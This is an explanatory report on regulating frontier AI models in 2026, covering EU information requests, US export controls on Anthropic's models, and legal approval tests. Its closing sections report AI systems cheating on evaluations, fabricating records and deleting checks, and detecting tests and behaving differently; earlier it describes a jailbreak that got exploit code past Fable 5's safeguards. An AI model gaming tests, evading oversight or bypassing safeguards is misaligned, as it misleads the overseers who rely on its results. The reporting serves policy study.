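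The Commission sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose AI ("GPAI"). Mondaq (2026) gives 29 August, which cannot be right, because Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 2026). Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) also reported the requests on 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend, which Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) mentions.

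In one set of requests, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. In another set, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright, mainly those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. According to Euractiv, if a company does not reply, the Commission can send another request and then impose a fine. Article 101 does not expressly require a second request.

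Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them. So OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had caused the alarm, may not have received a formal request.

The Commission made its most direct threat on 11 September, after further reports about OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", which is stronger than the text of Article 93 supports. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. On 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency had been testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5.

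By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The newsletter also describes an open letter in which campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers urged the EU to move beyond information requests to evaluations, market removal and fines. As of early December 2026, the Commission had announced no fines and no restriction, withdrawal or recall of any model under these powers.

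The AI Office has a small staff for this work. In July it had 145 people, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The Omnibus has added to the office's duties.

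Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, and that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models without waiting for a major accident. Christoph finds some support for this in the enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect, and then against TikTok, Meta and others. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but he argues that the platforms took compliance more seriously once the Commission began asking questions and publishing preliminary findings.

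The case for early evaluations is much stronger than the case for early fines. An evaluation punishes nobody, and without one the Commission cannot request mitigation measures for a systemic risk. The Commission's reasons for caution apply mostly to fines. Companies may volunteer more in private talks than in a formal case, and losing an early case in court would weaken every later threat. President Trump had also accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it fined Google €890 million under a different law.

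### Data protection law

Under the GDPR, an organisation planning a risky use of personal data must first write an impact assessment. If the assessment shows that the risk would still be high after the planned safeguards, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult its national privacy regulator before starting. If the regulator thinks the plan would break the law, it has eight weeks to give written advice, or up to 14 weeks for a complex case, and can pause this deadline while it waits for information. It can also use its general powers, which include banning the processing. The regulator's silence does not count as approval under the GDPR, so it can still issue an order later.

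Organisations seldom use this consultation procedure, because they decide for themselves whether the remaining risk is high. A company that finds the risk high can avoid filing by adding safeguards until it no longer rates the risk as high, or by judging the same risk more leniently. Failing to consult when the law requires it can bring a fine, but the regulator would first have to see the assessment and disagree with it.

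Regulators have delayed launches through informal pressure, without any Article 36 filing. In June 2023, Google postponed the European release of its chatbot Bard after the Irish Data Protection Commission said it had not seen an impact assessment. Google released Bard in the EU a month later, with changes. The regulator did not need to issue an order, because Google preferred a short delay to launching amid a dispute.

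On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. It objected that OpenAI had not properly informed people about the use of their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age check. The Garante could act alone because OpenAI then had no office in the EU. When a company has one, the regulator in that country normally takes the lead.

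None of the Garante's objections concerned what ChatGPT might help someone do. A chatbot that fully protected its users' privacy would have passed even if it gave useful advice on nerve agents. But the order was fast, and it put the burden of delay on the company.

The order against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was faster still and probably achieved less. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found the reply wholly insufficient, and on 30 January ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had published the weights of its models, so people in Italy could still run their own copies. Someone who does that sends no data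 to DeepSeek, so there is no processing by DeepSeek for the Garante to prohibit.

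## How the United States blocked AI models in 2026 without a statutory test

In June 2026 the US government forced two of the world's most capable AI models offline worldwide, although no statute lets a US official refuse a model for being unsafe. It used export control law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and technology away from foreign adversaries. Two weeks later it held back a third model by asking the developer to wait.

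### Mythos and the executive order

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes the panic this caused in the White House, which had promised to free AI from government constraints, and adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos by early May. The Commerce Department responded with agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

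Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), followed on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom officials and the developer choose together. That release can come well before the public launch. The Information had reported a draft plan for developers to share models with the government up to 90 days in advance.

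The order states that it does not create mandatory licensing, but that statement applies only to the section that sets up this scheme. Another clause preserves the powers agencies already had under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its launch, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

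Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised this with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

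At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to stop chip makers from supplying particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

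Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used that section before. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

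Lutnick's letter named that risk but gave no evidence for it, and did not justify the need for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg story in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, or why a rule about a few countries justified a restriction on all foreigners. Anthropic had to infer the reason from conversations with officials and a report it believed they had relied on.

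### Is using a chatbot an export?

Export control law covers technology that leaves the country, and also technology that a company "releases" to a foreign national inside it. If Anthropic gave a Canadian engineer the weights of Fable 5, the law would probably apply. But a Canadian customer who types a question and gets an answer never sees the model's weights, code or design. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department said that remote use of software is not an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

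The department's lawyers could argue that a rival can extract some of the technology through ordinary use by training its own model on Fable's answers, a process called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay doubts this argument because the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country do not cover a program's compiled code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

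The stronger reply is that some answers are controlled technology, such as working instructions for a cyberweapon. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein discussed this theory in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), before the letter became public, and thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face. But if only certain answers are exports, a ban on all foreign access makes sense only where the guardrails cannot block those answers. The legal argument therefore depends on how serious Amazon's discovery was, which is disputed.

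### The administration's account

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a partner trusted by both the administration and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way past the safeguards) that could make a cyberweapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and imposed controls as a last resort when the company refused. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). Other sources told the channel that officials had made clear beforehand that Fable would be the first test case for the executive order.

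A source close to Anthropic disputed this, saying that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Both accounts of the refusal could be true, since Amodei could have declined to withdraw the product while offering to repair it.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body. He also said that the letter had not gone through the interagency review that licence applications get, and that it did not need to.

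Anthropic has published more evidence than the government has. It says every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the exploit that Fable wrote for Amazon. It also says CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". That seems to conflict with Kessler's answer, though strong safeguards can still have a serious weakness. Anthropic also had a strong incentive to describe this one as small.

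### How Anthropic got its models back

According to WIRED's reporting, which Lau and colleagues summarise, White House officials first said they would allow a new release only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could bypass the guardrails on any of its frontier models. Security experts thought this might be impossible. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted about 100 vetted companies, federal agencies and laboratories from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

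In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments that Lutnick recorded in his final letter: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The company separately promised officials early access to its most capable models and a share of its computing power for government research.

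The department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing the government, objects that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). This amounted to a conditional approval, although Anthropic had already launched the product and nobody had published the test it had to pass.

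### GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of launching it generally as planned. It had given the partners' names to the government. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". The request to limit the release reportedly came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy, because of the same worries about hacking.

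The government issued no order, so it cited no statute. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI had called the arrangement a short-term step and could in principle have refused. But it agreed two weeks after a competitor had lost its best products in an evening. S&P Global reports that Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau can restrict models whose developers ignore the voluntary scheme.

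### Objections in Congress and in court

Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask what the legal basis was and when access would return. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the administration was deciding company by company who gets the newest model, with no law or process. At Kessler's hearing, the Democrat Gregory Meeks objected to making major policy in private letters, and fellow Democrat Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

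Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but one of its customers, a legal software company called Legion LegalTech, went to court. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, arguing that the government had exceeded both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers law (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). The department lifted the controls a week later. Legion then dropped the suit, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no judge decided whether access to a model is an export. The department can argue that it is next time too, and if it again lifts the controls within three weeks, the next case may end the same way.

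### The unpublished framework and the auditors

The executive order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework and the classified tests. They reportedly finished in early August and did not publish the framework, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Several senators wrote to ask what was in it.

Public pressure grew in September, after hacks by OpenAI's agents. On 29 September, the leaders of the largest AI companies signed a one-page accord with President Trump at the White House. They endorsed four layers of controls, including internal evaluations, outside audits and reviews by each company's board. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that the accord has no legal weight, though Trump called it "morally binding" and its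 recommendations could later be written into law.

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to coordinate the policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads the force, and its leaders report to the president and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The vice chair, Scott Kupor, said the government would not just wait for companies to report that they had done their work. He suggests in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still check and enforce compliance. Senator Adam Schiff, whose MONITOR Act would legally require approval before launch, rejected self-policing four days after the force's creation.

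On 3 December, the force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety, and to have minimum internal control standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company that misses either date breaks no law. The White House's statement, as CNA reports it, gives the auditors no power to stop a release.

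### Five questions, few public answers

The NSA director applies a threshold to decide which models to review. The threshold measures only hacking ability, and its level is secret. The first section's imaginary model, which leaked twelve answers about a nerve agent, would fall outside the scheme if its hacking ability were mediocre. The threshold did not exist in June. Officials acted against Anthropic after launch because of another company's discovery, and against OpenAI before launch for reasons they have described only in general terms.

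The NSA's threshold determines which models the framework covers, but no public document says what developers must show before releasing a covered model. The export regulation's phrase "unacceptable risk" could in principle serve as a test, but officials never explained how they applied it. They first asked for a guarantee against every jailbreak, then accepted a fix for one, along with promises. That may be ordinary bargaining, but it gives the next developer little idea of what to prepare.

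The government formally has to find that a risk exists before it sends an "is informed" letter, but in practice Anthropic carried the burden of proof, because its models stayed offline until officials were satisfied. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) proposes shifting that burden to the government. To restrict an American model that runs only on its developer's servers, officials would first have to show that the same capability is not already available in foreign models or in models anyone can download. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models would then have been central evidence.

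If a licence is required and the government does not respond, access remains prohibited. The executive order has no rule for what happens under the voluntary framework if the government has not responded when the 30 days run out. A developer could presumably launch, since it never needed permission, but OpenAI waited for an answer.

The cabinet secretary who sent the June letters also withdrew them. Congress could overrule such decisions by changing the law. Suing is a doubtful route, even for a plaintiff that acts faster than Legion did, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency.

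### Licensing in disguise, or a justified emergency

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this a de facto licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. Its main worry is favouritism, since officials who secretly choose a model's first users could give it to only one political party before an election, or delay one company's release while clearing that of a rival in which the president's family has invested. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who opposes FDA-style approval for AI, also criticises the current practice. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), he argues that it is in some ways worse than FDA-style approval, because the FDA has to decide on technical grounds, give reasons and answer to Congress.

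Anthropic's history with the administration gives a specific reason for the worry. Earlier in 2026, the government put the company on a national security blacklist after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic said GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable, but the government reportedly had no plans to restrict GPT-5.5. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls.

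There is a respectable case for the government's actions. If a jailbreak really did unlock the hacking abilities that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos, waiting months for rulemaking would have been negligent, and export control was the fast tool the government had. Shakeel Hashim, who edits the newsletter Transformer, thought a licensing regime was inevitable and was glad that officials were acting at all, even without defined standards. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The GPT-5.6 delay also counts against the theory that the government acted purely out of vendetta, because OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the White House.

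The evidence suggests the government was improvising more than carrying out a plan to punish one company, though OpenAI got a request and a twelve-day delay while Anthropic was threatened with criminal penalties. The difference may be due to Amodei's refusal to withdraw the models or to the blacklist, but nobody outside the government can tell which without published reasons. Anthropic says officials should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). It also warned that if the government treated every narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model.

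## The legal test: what a plan must show to pass

Anthropic got its models back in June 2026, but no official published the test they had to pass. Older laws are more specific. American environmental law requires officials to study a project's harm before they approve it, but lets them approve a harmful project. European nature law forbids approval until officials are sure that the project will not harm a protected site. American drug law requires that a product work and that its benefits outweigh its dangers. Lawmakers could adapt any of these tests for AI, but the tests require very different evidence, and nobody can yet produce some of that evidence for a frontier model.

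### Study without refusal

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires US federal agencies to write a "detailed statement" of the foreseeable effects and the alternatives for any "major Federal action" that would significantly affect the environment. Such actions can include building, funding or permitting a large project. The Act does not specify what an agency must do if the effects are severe.

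A dispute over a ski resort settled what that omission means. In the 1980s the US Forest Service proposed to permit a resort for up to 8,200 skiers at a time on Sandy Butte, a mountain in Washington State. In its statement, the Service estimated that the resort and the development it would bring nearby would reduce the local mule deer herd by no more than 15%. The state's game department feared a loss of more than half. An appeals court held that the Service had to analyse the worst case and adopt a plan to protect the deer before it issued a permit.

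The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), though the resort was never built. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the Service could lawfully have permitted the resort "notwithstanding the loss of 15 percent, 50 percent, or even 100 percent" of the herd, if it had studied the loss first. As HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of the state's history, notes, the Court held that the Act requires agencies to discuss protective measures in enough detail but not to adopt them.

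The Court went further in 2025. Seven Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which must approve new lines, held six public meetings, collected more than 1,900 comments and wrote a statement of more than 3,600 pages. It approved the railway in December 2021, finding that the economic benefits outweighed the damage. An appeals court cancelled the approval because the Board had not fully studied the extra drilling at one end of the line and the extra refining at the other.

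All eight justices who took part in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* sided with the Board. Justice Brett Kavanaugh (2025), writing for five of them, called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". The Board did not have to study separate projects that it had no power to regulate. He added that even a defective statement need not undo an approval unless there is reason to think a better one might have changed the agency's decision.

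That limit on scope would matter for AI because a developer filing under a law modelled on NEPA could describe its own chatbot and leave out products that other companies might build on the same model, if those fell outside the regulator's authority.

Procedural laws do stop projects in practice, because opponents can delay them by suing over the paperwork. Construction of the Utah railway in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* had not begun three and a half years after its approval. The Cato Institute's essay on the case complains that some lower courts had turned a duty to study a project's effects into a powerful tool for defeating infrastructure, although the Supreme Court has never ruled for a NEPA challenger. So a procedural test can cause long delays and still offer no protection against a harmful plan whose paperwork is done well.

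### "No reasonable scientific doubt"

The European Union's 1992 Habitats Directive protects a network of natural sites that covers nearly a fifth of EU land. Article 6(3) applies to any plan or project likely to have a significant effect on such a site, alone or in combination with others. National authorities must assess the plan against the site's conservation objectives, such as keeping enough shellfish in a bay to feed its wading birds. They may agree to the plan "only after having ascertained that it will not adversely affect the integrity" of the site.

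The EU's Court of Justice explained how sure the authorities must be in its 2004 *Waddenzee* judgment. The Dutch government had issued annual licences for mechanical cockle dredging in the Wadden Sea. Conservation groups argued that the dredging damaged the seabed and took food from birds, and scientists had not settled the question. The court held that each annual licence needed its own assessment, and that officials could grant a licence only where "no reasonable scientific doubt remains as to the absence of such effects". Because doubt remained, the Dutch court annulled the licences, and mechanical cockle dredging in the Wadden Sea ended.

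Under this test, a gap in the science counts against the plan. An American agency can read the same inconclusive studies and approve, since NEPA asks only whether it looked. (The US has outcome tests too, for example on wetlands and endangered species.)

Under Article 6(4) of the Directive, a plan that fails the test can still go ahead if there is no alternative, if it serves "imperative reasons of overriding public interest", and if the government compensates for the damage, usually by creating or restoring habitat elsewhere. Few ordinary businesses can meet those conditions.

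### What the strict test did to Dutch permits

Nitrogen from manure, traffic and factories settles on heaths, bogs and dunes, where it feeds grasses that crowd out rarer plants. Many protected Dutch sites already received more nitrogen than they could tolerate, so almost any new source, from a cattle shed to a housing estate, risked failing the legal test.

In 2015 the government tried to allow more new projects. Officials estimated how far nitrogen levels would fall in the following years because of cleaner farming and restoration work, and allocated part of that expected fall to new projects before it happened. The smallest projects did not need a permit.

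The Court of Justice ruled in November 2018 that authorities could count on such measures only if the benefits were certain at the time of the assessment. On 29 May 2019 the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, applied that ruling and held that authorities could not grant permits on the basis of the programme. By a widely repeated estimate, about 18,000 building and infrastructure projects stalled or came into doubt. Around 3,000 farms and other businesses that had followed the programme's rules turned out to have no valid permission.

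The government then cut the daytime speed limit on motorways to 100 kilometres an hour, partly to make room for nitrogen emissions from housing construction. In 2021 it exempted construction work from the nitrogen test. The Council of State struck down the exemption in November 2022, in a case about Porthos, a project to store carbon dioxide from Rotterdam's industry under the North Sea. Porthos passed the test in August 2023 because its backers had studied each affected site and shown that the temporary construction emissions would do no harm.

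A plan can therefore pass a strict test if there is good enough evidence about a bounded question. The trouble in the Netherlands was that many projects each added very little nitrogen to sites that were already overloaded, and the law had no category for a harm too small to matter. Years of political conflict followed, including mass protests by farmers. But successive governments had put off cutting nitrogen for as long as permits were being granted.

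Developers often release a model with known weaknesses and promise to improve its filters. If the Court of Justice's reasoning in the 2018 ruling were applied to AI, an official could count only safeguards that demonstrably work on the day of the decision, not promised improvements.

### Benefit against risk

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company shipped 633 crates of a new liquid medicine, sold mainly for strep throat in children. *Certified Safe* recounts that the company's laboratory had approved it based on its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded with a 1938 law requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and in 1962 it also required them to show that the drug works.

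The statute requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, defined as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including clinical trials, by qualified experts. The evidence must be good enough for such experts to conclude fairly and responsibly that the drug has the claimed effect under the conditions of use on its label. In a typical trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who got which. The FDA has traditionally wanted two such trials, but since 1997 the law has allowed it to accept one with confirmatory evidence.

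The FDA must also refuse a drug if the tests do not show that it is safe under the conditions on its label. No effective drug is harmless, so in practice "safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks for the patients who will take it. A cancer treatment can therefore pass even if it makes people violently ill, a side effect that would disqualify a hay fever remedy.

A case from 2024 shows how demanding this is. Lykos Therapeutics sought approval for MDMA (ecstasy), given alongside psychotherapy, to treat post-traumatic stress disorder. In the second of its two main trials, 71% of the patients given MDMA no longer met the criteria for the disorder afterwards, against 48% of those given a placebo. But more than 90% of the patients who took MDMA guessed correctly that they had, so their expectations may have produced part of the improvement. The FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 2 that the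 data did not show effectiveness, and 10 to 1 that the benefits did not outweigh the risks. In August the agency declined to approve the treatment and asked for another trial.

Lykos had good results, but its experiment could not separate the drug's effect from the effect of patients knowing they had taken it. AI evaluators now have a similar problem.

### Is a model enough like a drug?

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell published the first full academic treatment of the question, *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They conclude, for four reasons, that approval regulation would fit frontier AI badly if it were transferred without changes.

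Approval rules are harder to design for AI than for drugs. A drug is a molecule at a dose, but a developer can change a model's instructions, tools or training every week, and the regulator has to decide when it has become a different product. Nobody can list the possible harms from a model, let alone attach probabilities to them. The harms may also spread beyond users. A bad drug mostly hurts the people who take it, whereas a model that helps somebody release a pathogen hurts people who never used it. Finally, one company may train the model, another adapt it, and a third put it into a product, so it is unclear who should run the experiments and who should hold the licence.

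Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval regulation, but they argue that regulators should learn from lighter forms of AI regulation and from better testing methods, which could shrink some of these gaps. *Certified Safe*, published the same month, is more hopeful. It argues that very few companies can afford to train a frontier model and that they follow much the same steps, so a regulator would have a small, fairly uniform set of products to examine and would see evidence that firms now keep private. But the paper concedes that a threshold based on training compute may cover models that are safe.

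Daniel Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that AI models are not drugs. A drug's chemical properties are fixed, so its risks can be measured even when they are complicated, whereas a language model can receive nearly infinite inputs. Even developers with full access to their own models cannot eliminate false statements. Lyons expects a government certificate to provide at most a false sense of security, and the cost of getting one to favour established companies over startups. He would rely instead on companies' own incentives, and on lawsuits to identify, case by case, which capabilities and design choices cause real injury.

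Drugs and general-purpose models are used differently, and this affects the wording of the test. The FDA judges a drug under the conditions on its label. A general-purpose model has no such label, and an attacker would ignore one. But drug regulators sometimes look beyond intended use. In 2017 the FDA asked Endo to withdraw its opioid painkiller Opana ER because people were crushing and injecting the pills, which had contributed to an outbreak of HIV. The agency decided that the harm from misuse outweighed the benefit to patients who took the drug as directed.

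Lyons's best example also weakens his argument. He praises Anthropic for recognising the danger of Mythos through in-house tests. If a company's tests can establish that much before launch, so can a regulator's. What remains of his objection is that tests may find some dangers without ever showing that no others exist. Who reads the results may matter less than he hopes or fears. Relying on lawsuits also means waiting until somebody has been hurt. That may be tolerable when a chatbot gives bad legal advice, but it is a poor way to learn about risks from pathogens.

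### What an evaluation can establish

Evaluators' findings are most reliable when they concern capabilities. If a model carries out a cyberattack in a test, it can carry out that attack. A failure is weaker evidence, because better instructions or tools might have produced a success. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has studied more than 30 frontier systems in areas including cyber, chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

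Scores can also be too high when models cheat. The institute gave five leading models 475 test runs each and found that all five tried to cheat, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). They looked up answers online, probed the grading software or worked around network restrictions. When asked, the models named their behaviour and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI calls its figures lower-bound estimates because the AI system it used to spot cheating may have missed some. A regulator that read such scores without the logs could mistake a model that finds answers online for one that can break into a network.

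A regulator must also turn evidence of a model's capability into a legal finding. In one exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, specialists had 16 hours to work on a biology problem involving viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to match the reports without it, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its next danger threshold for biology. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision and asks what number would have changed it. A company can leave its own policy vague on this point, but an official refusing a product under a statute has to be able to explain why, for example, 15 days is acceptable and 25 is not.

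Showing that dangerous answers are rare also takes a large number of tests. The imaginary model in the first section gave dangerous answers in 2.4% of 500 attempts. From that sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4% to 4.2%. Even if none of the 500 attempts had produced a dangerous answer, the regulator could say with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below 0.6%, so a million similar attempts might still produce nearly 6,000 dangerous answers. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million attempts without a dangerous answer.

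Those figures hold only if the test attempts resemble real ones. Attackers invent new methods, and people may use a model in settings that no one tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every possible environment. The company therefore combines fixed tests with observation of real use and with AI agents that search for failures. Those agents have caught models using other people's credentials, deleting checks that blocked them, and fabricating records without telling the user.

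### When the model recognises the test

Many evaluations test whether a model would behave badly if it had the chance. The results are less informative if the model detects that it is being tested, just as the Lykos trial was less informative once patients knew what they had taken.

Frontier models now very often suspect that they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test by the UK's AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). The institute published its findings on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model that considers the possibility does not necessarily conclude that it is in a test, and even if it does, it may not behave differently.

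Anthropic has tried to identify the difference by examining signals inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, in 43% of the transcripts from the company's automated audits, a judge found that awareness of the test had shaped one of the model's choices. The post objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model look better or worse, or by how much. A regulator would need to know the direction and size of the effect to correct the score.

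An OpenAI study published in November found that models behaved worse when they thought they were being watched. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar cases from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Much seemed to depend on what the model thought the test was for. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, while those that guessed it was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only roughly, and that six models is a small sample.

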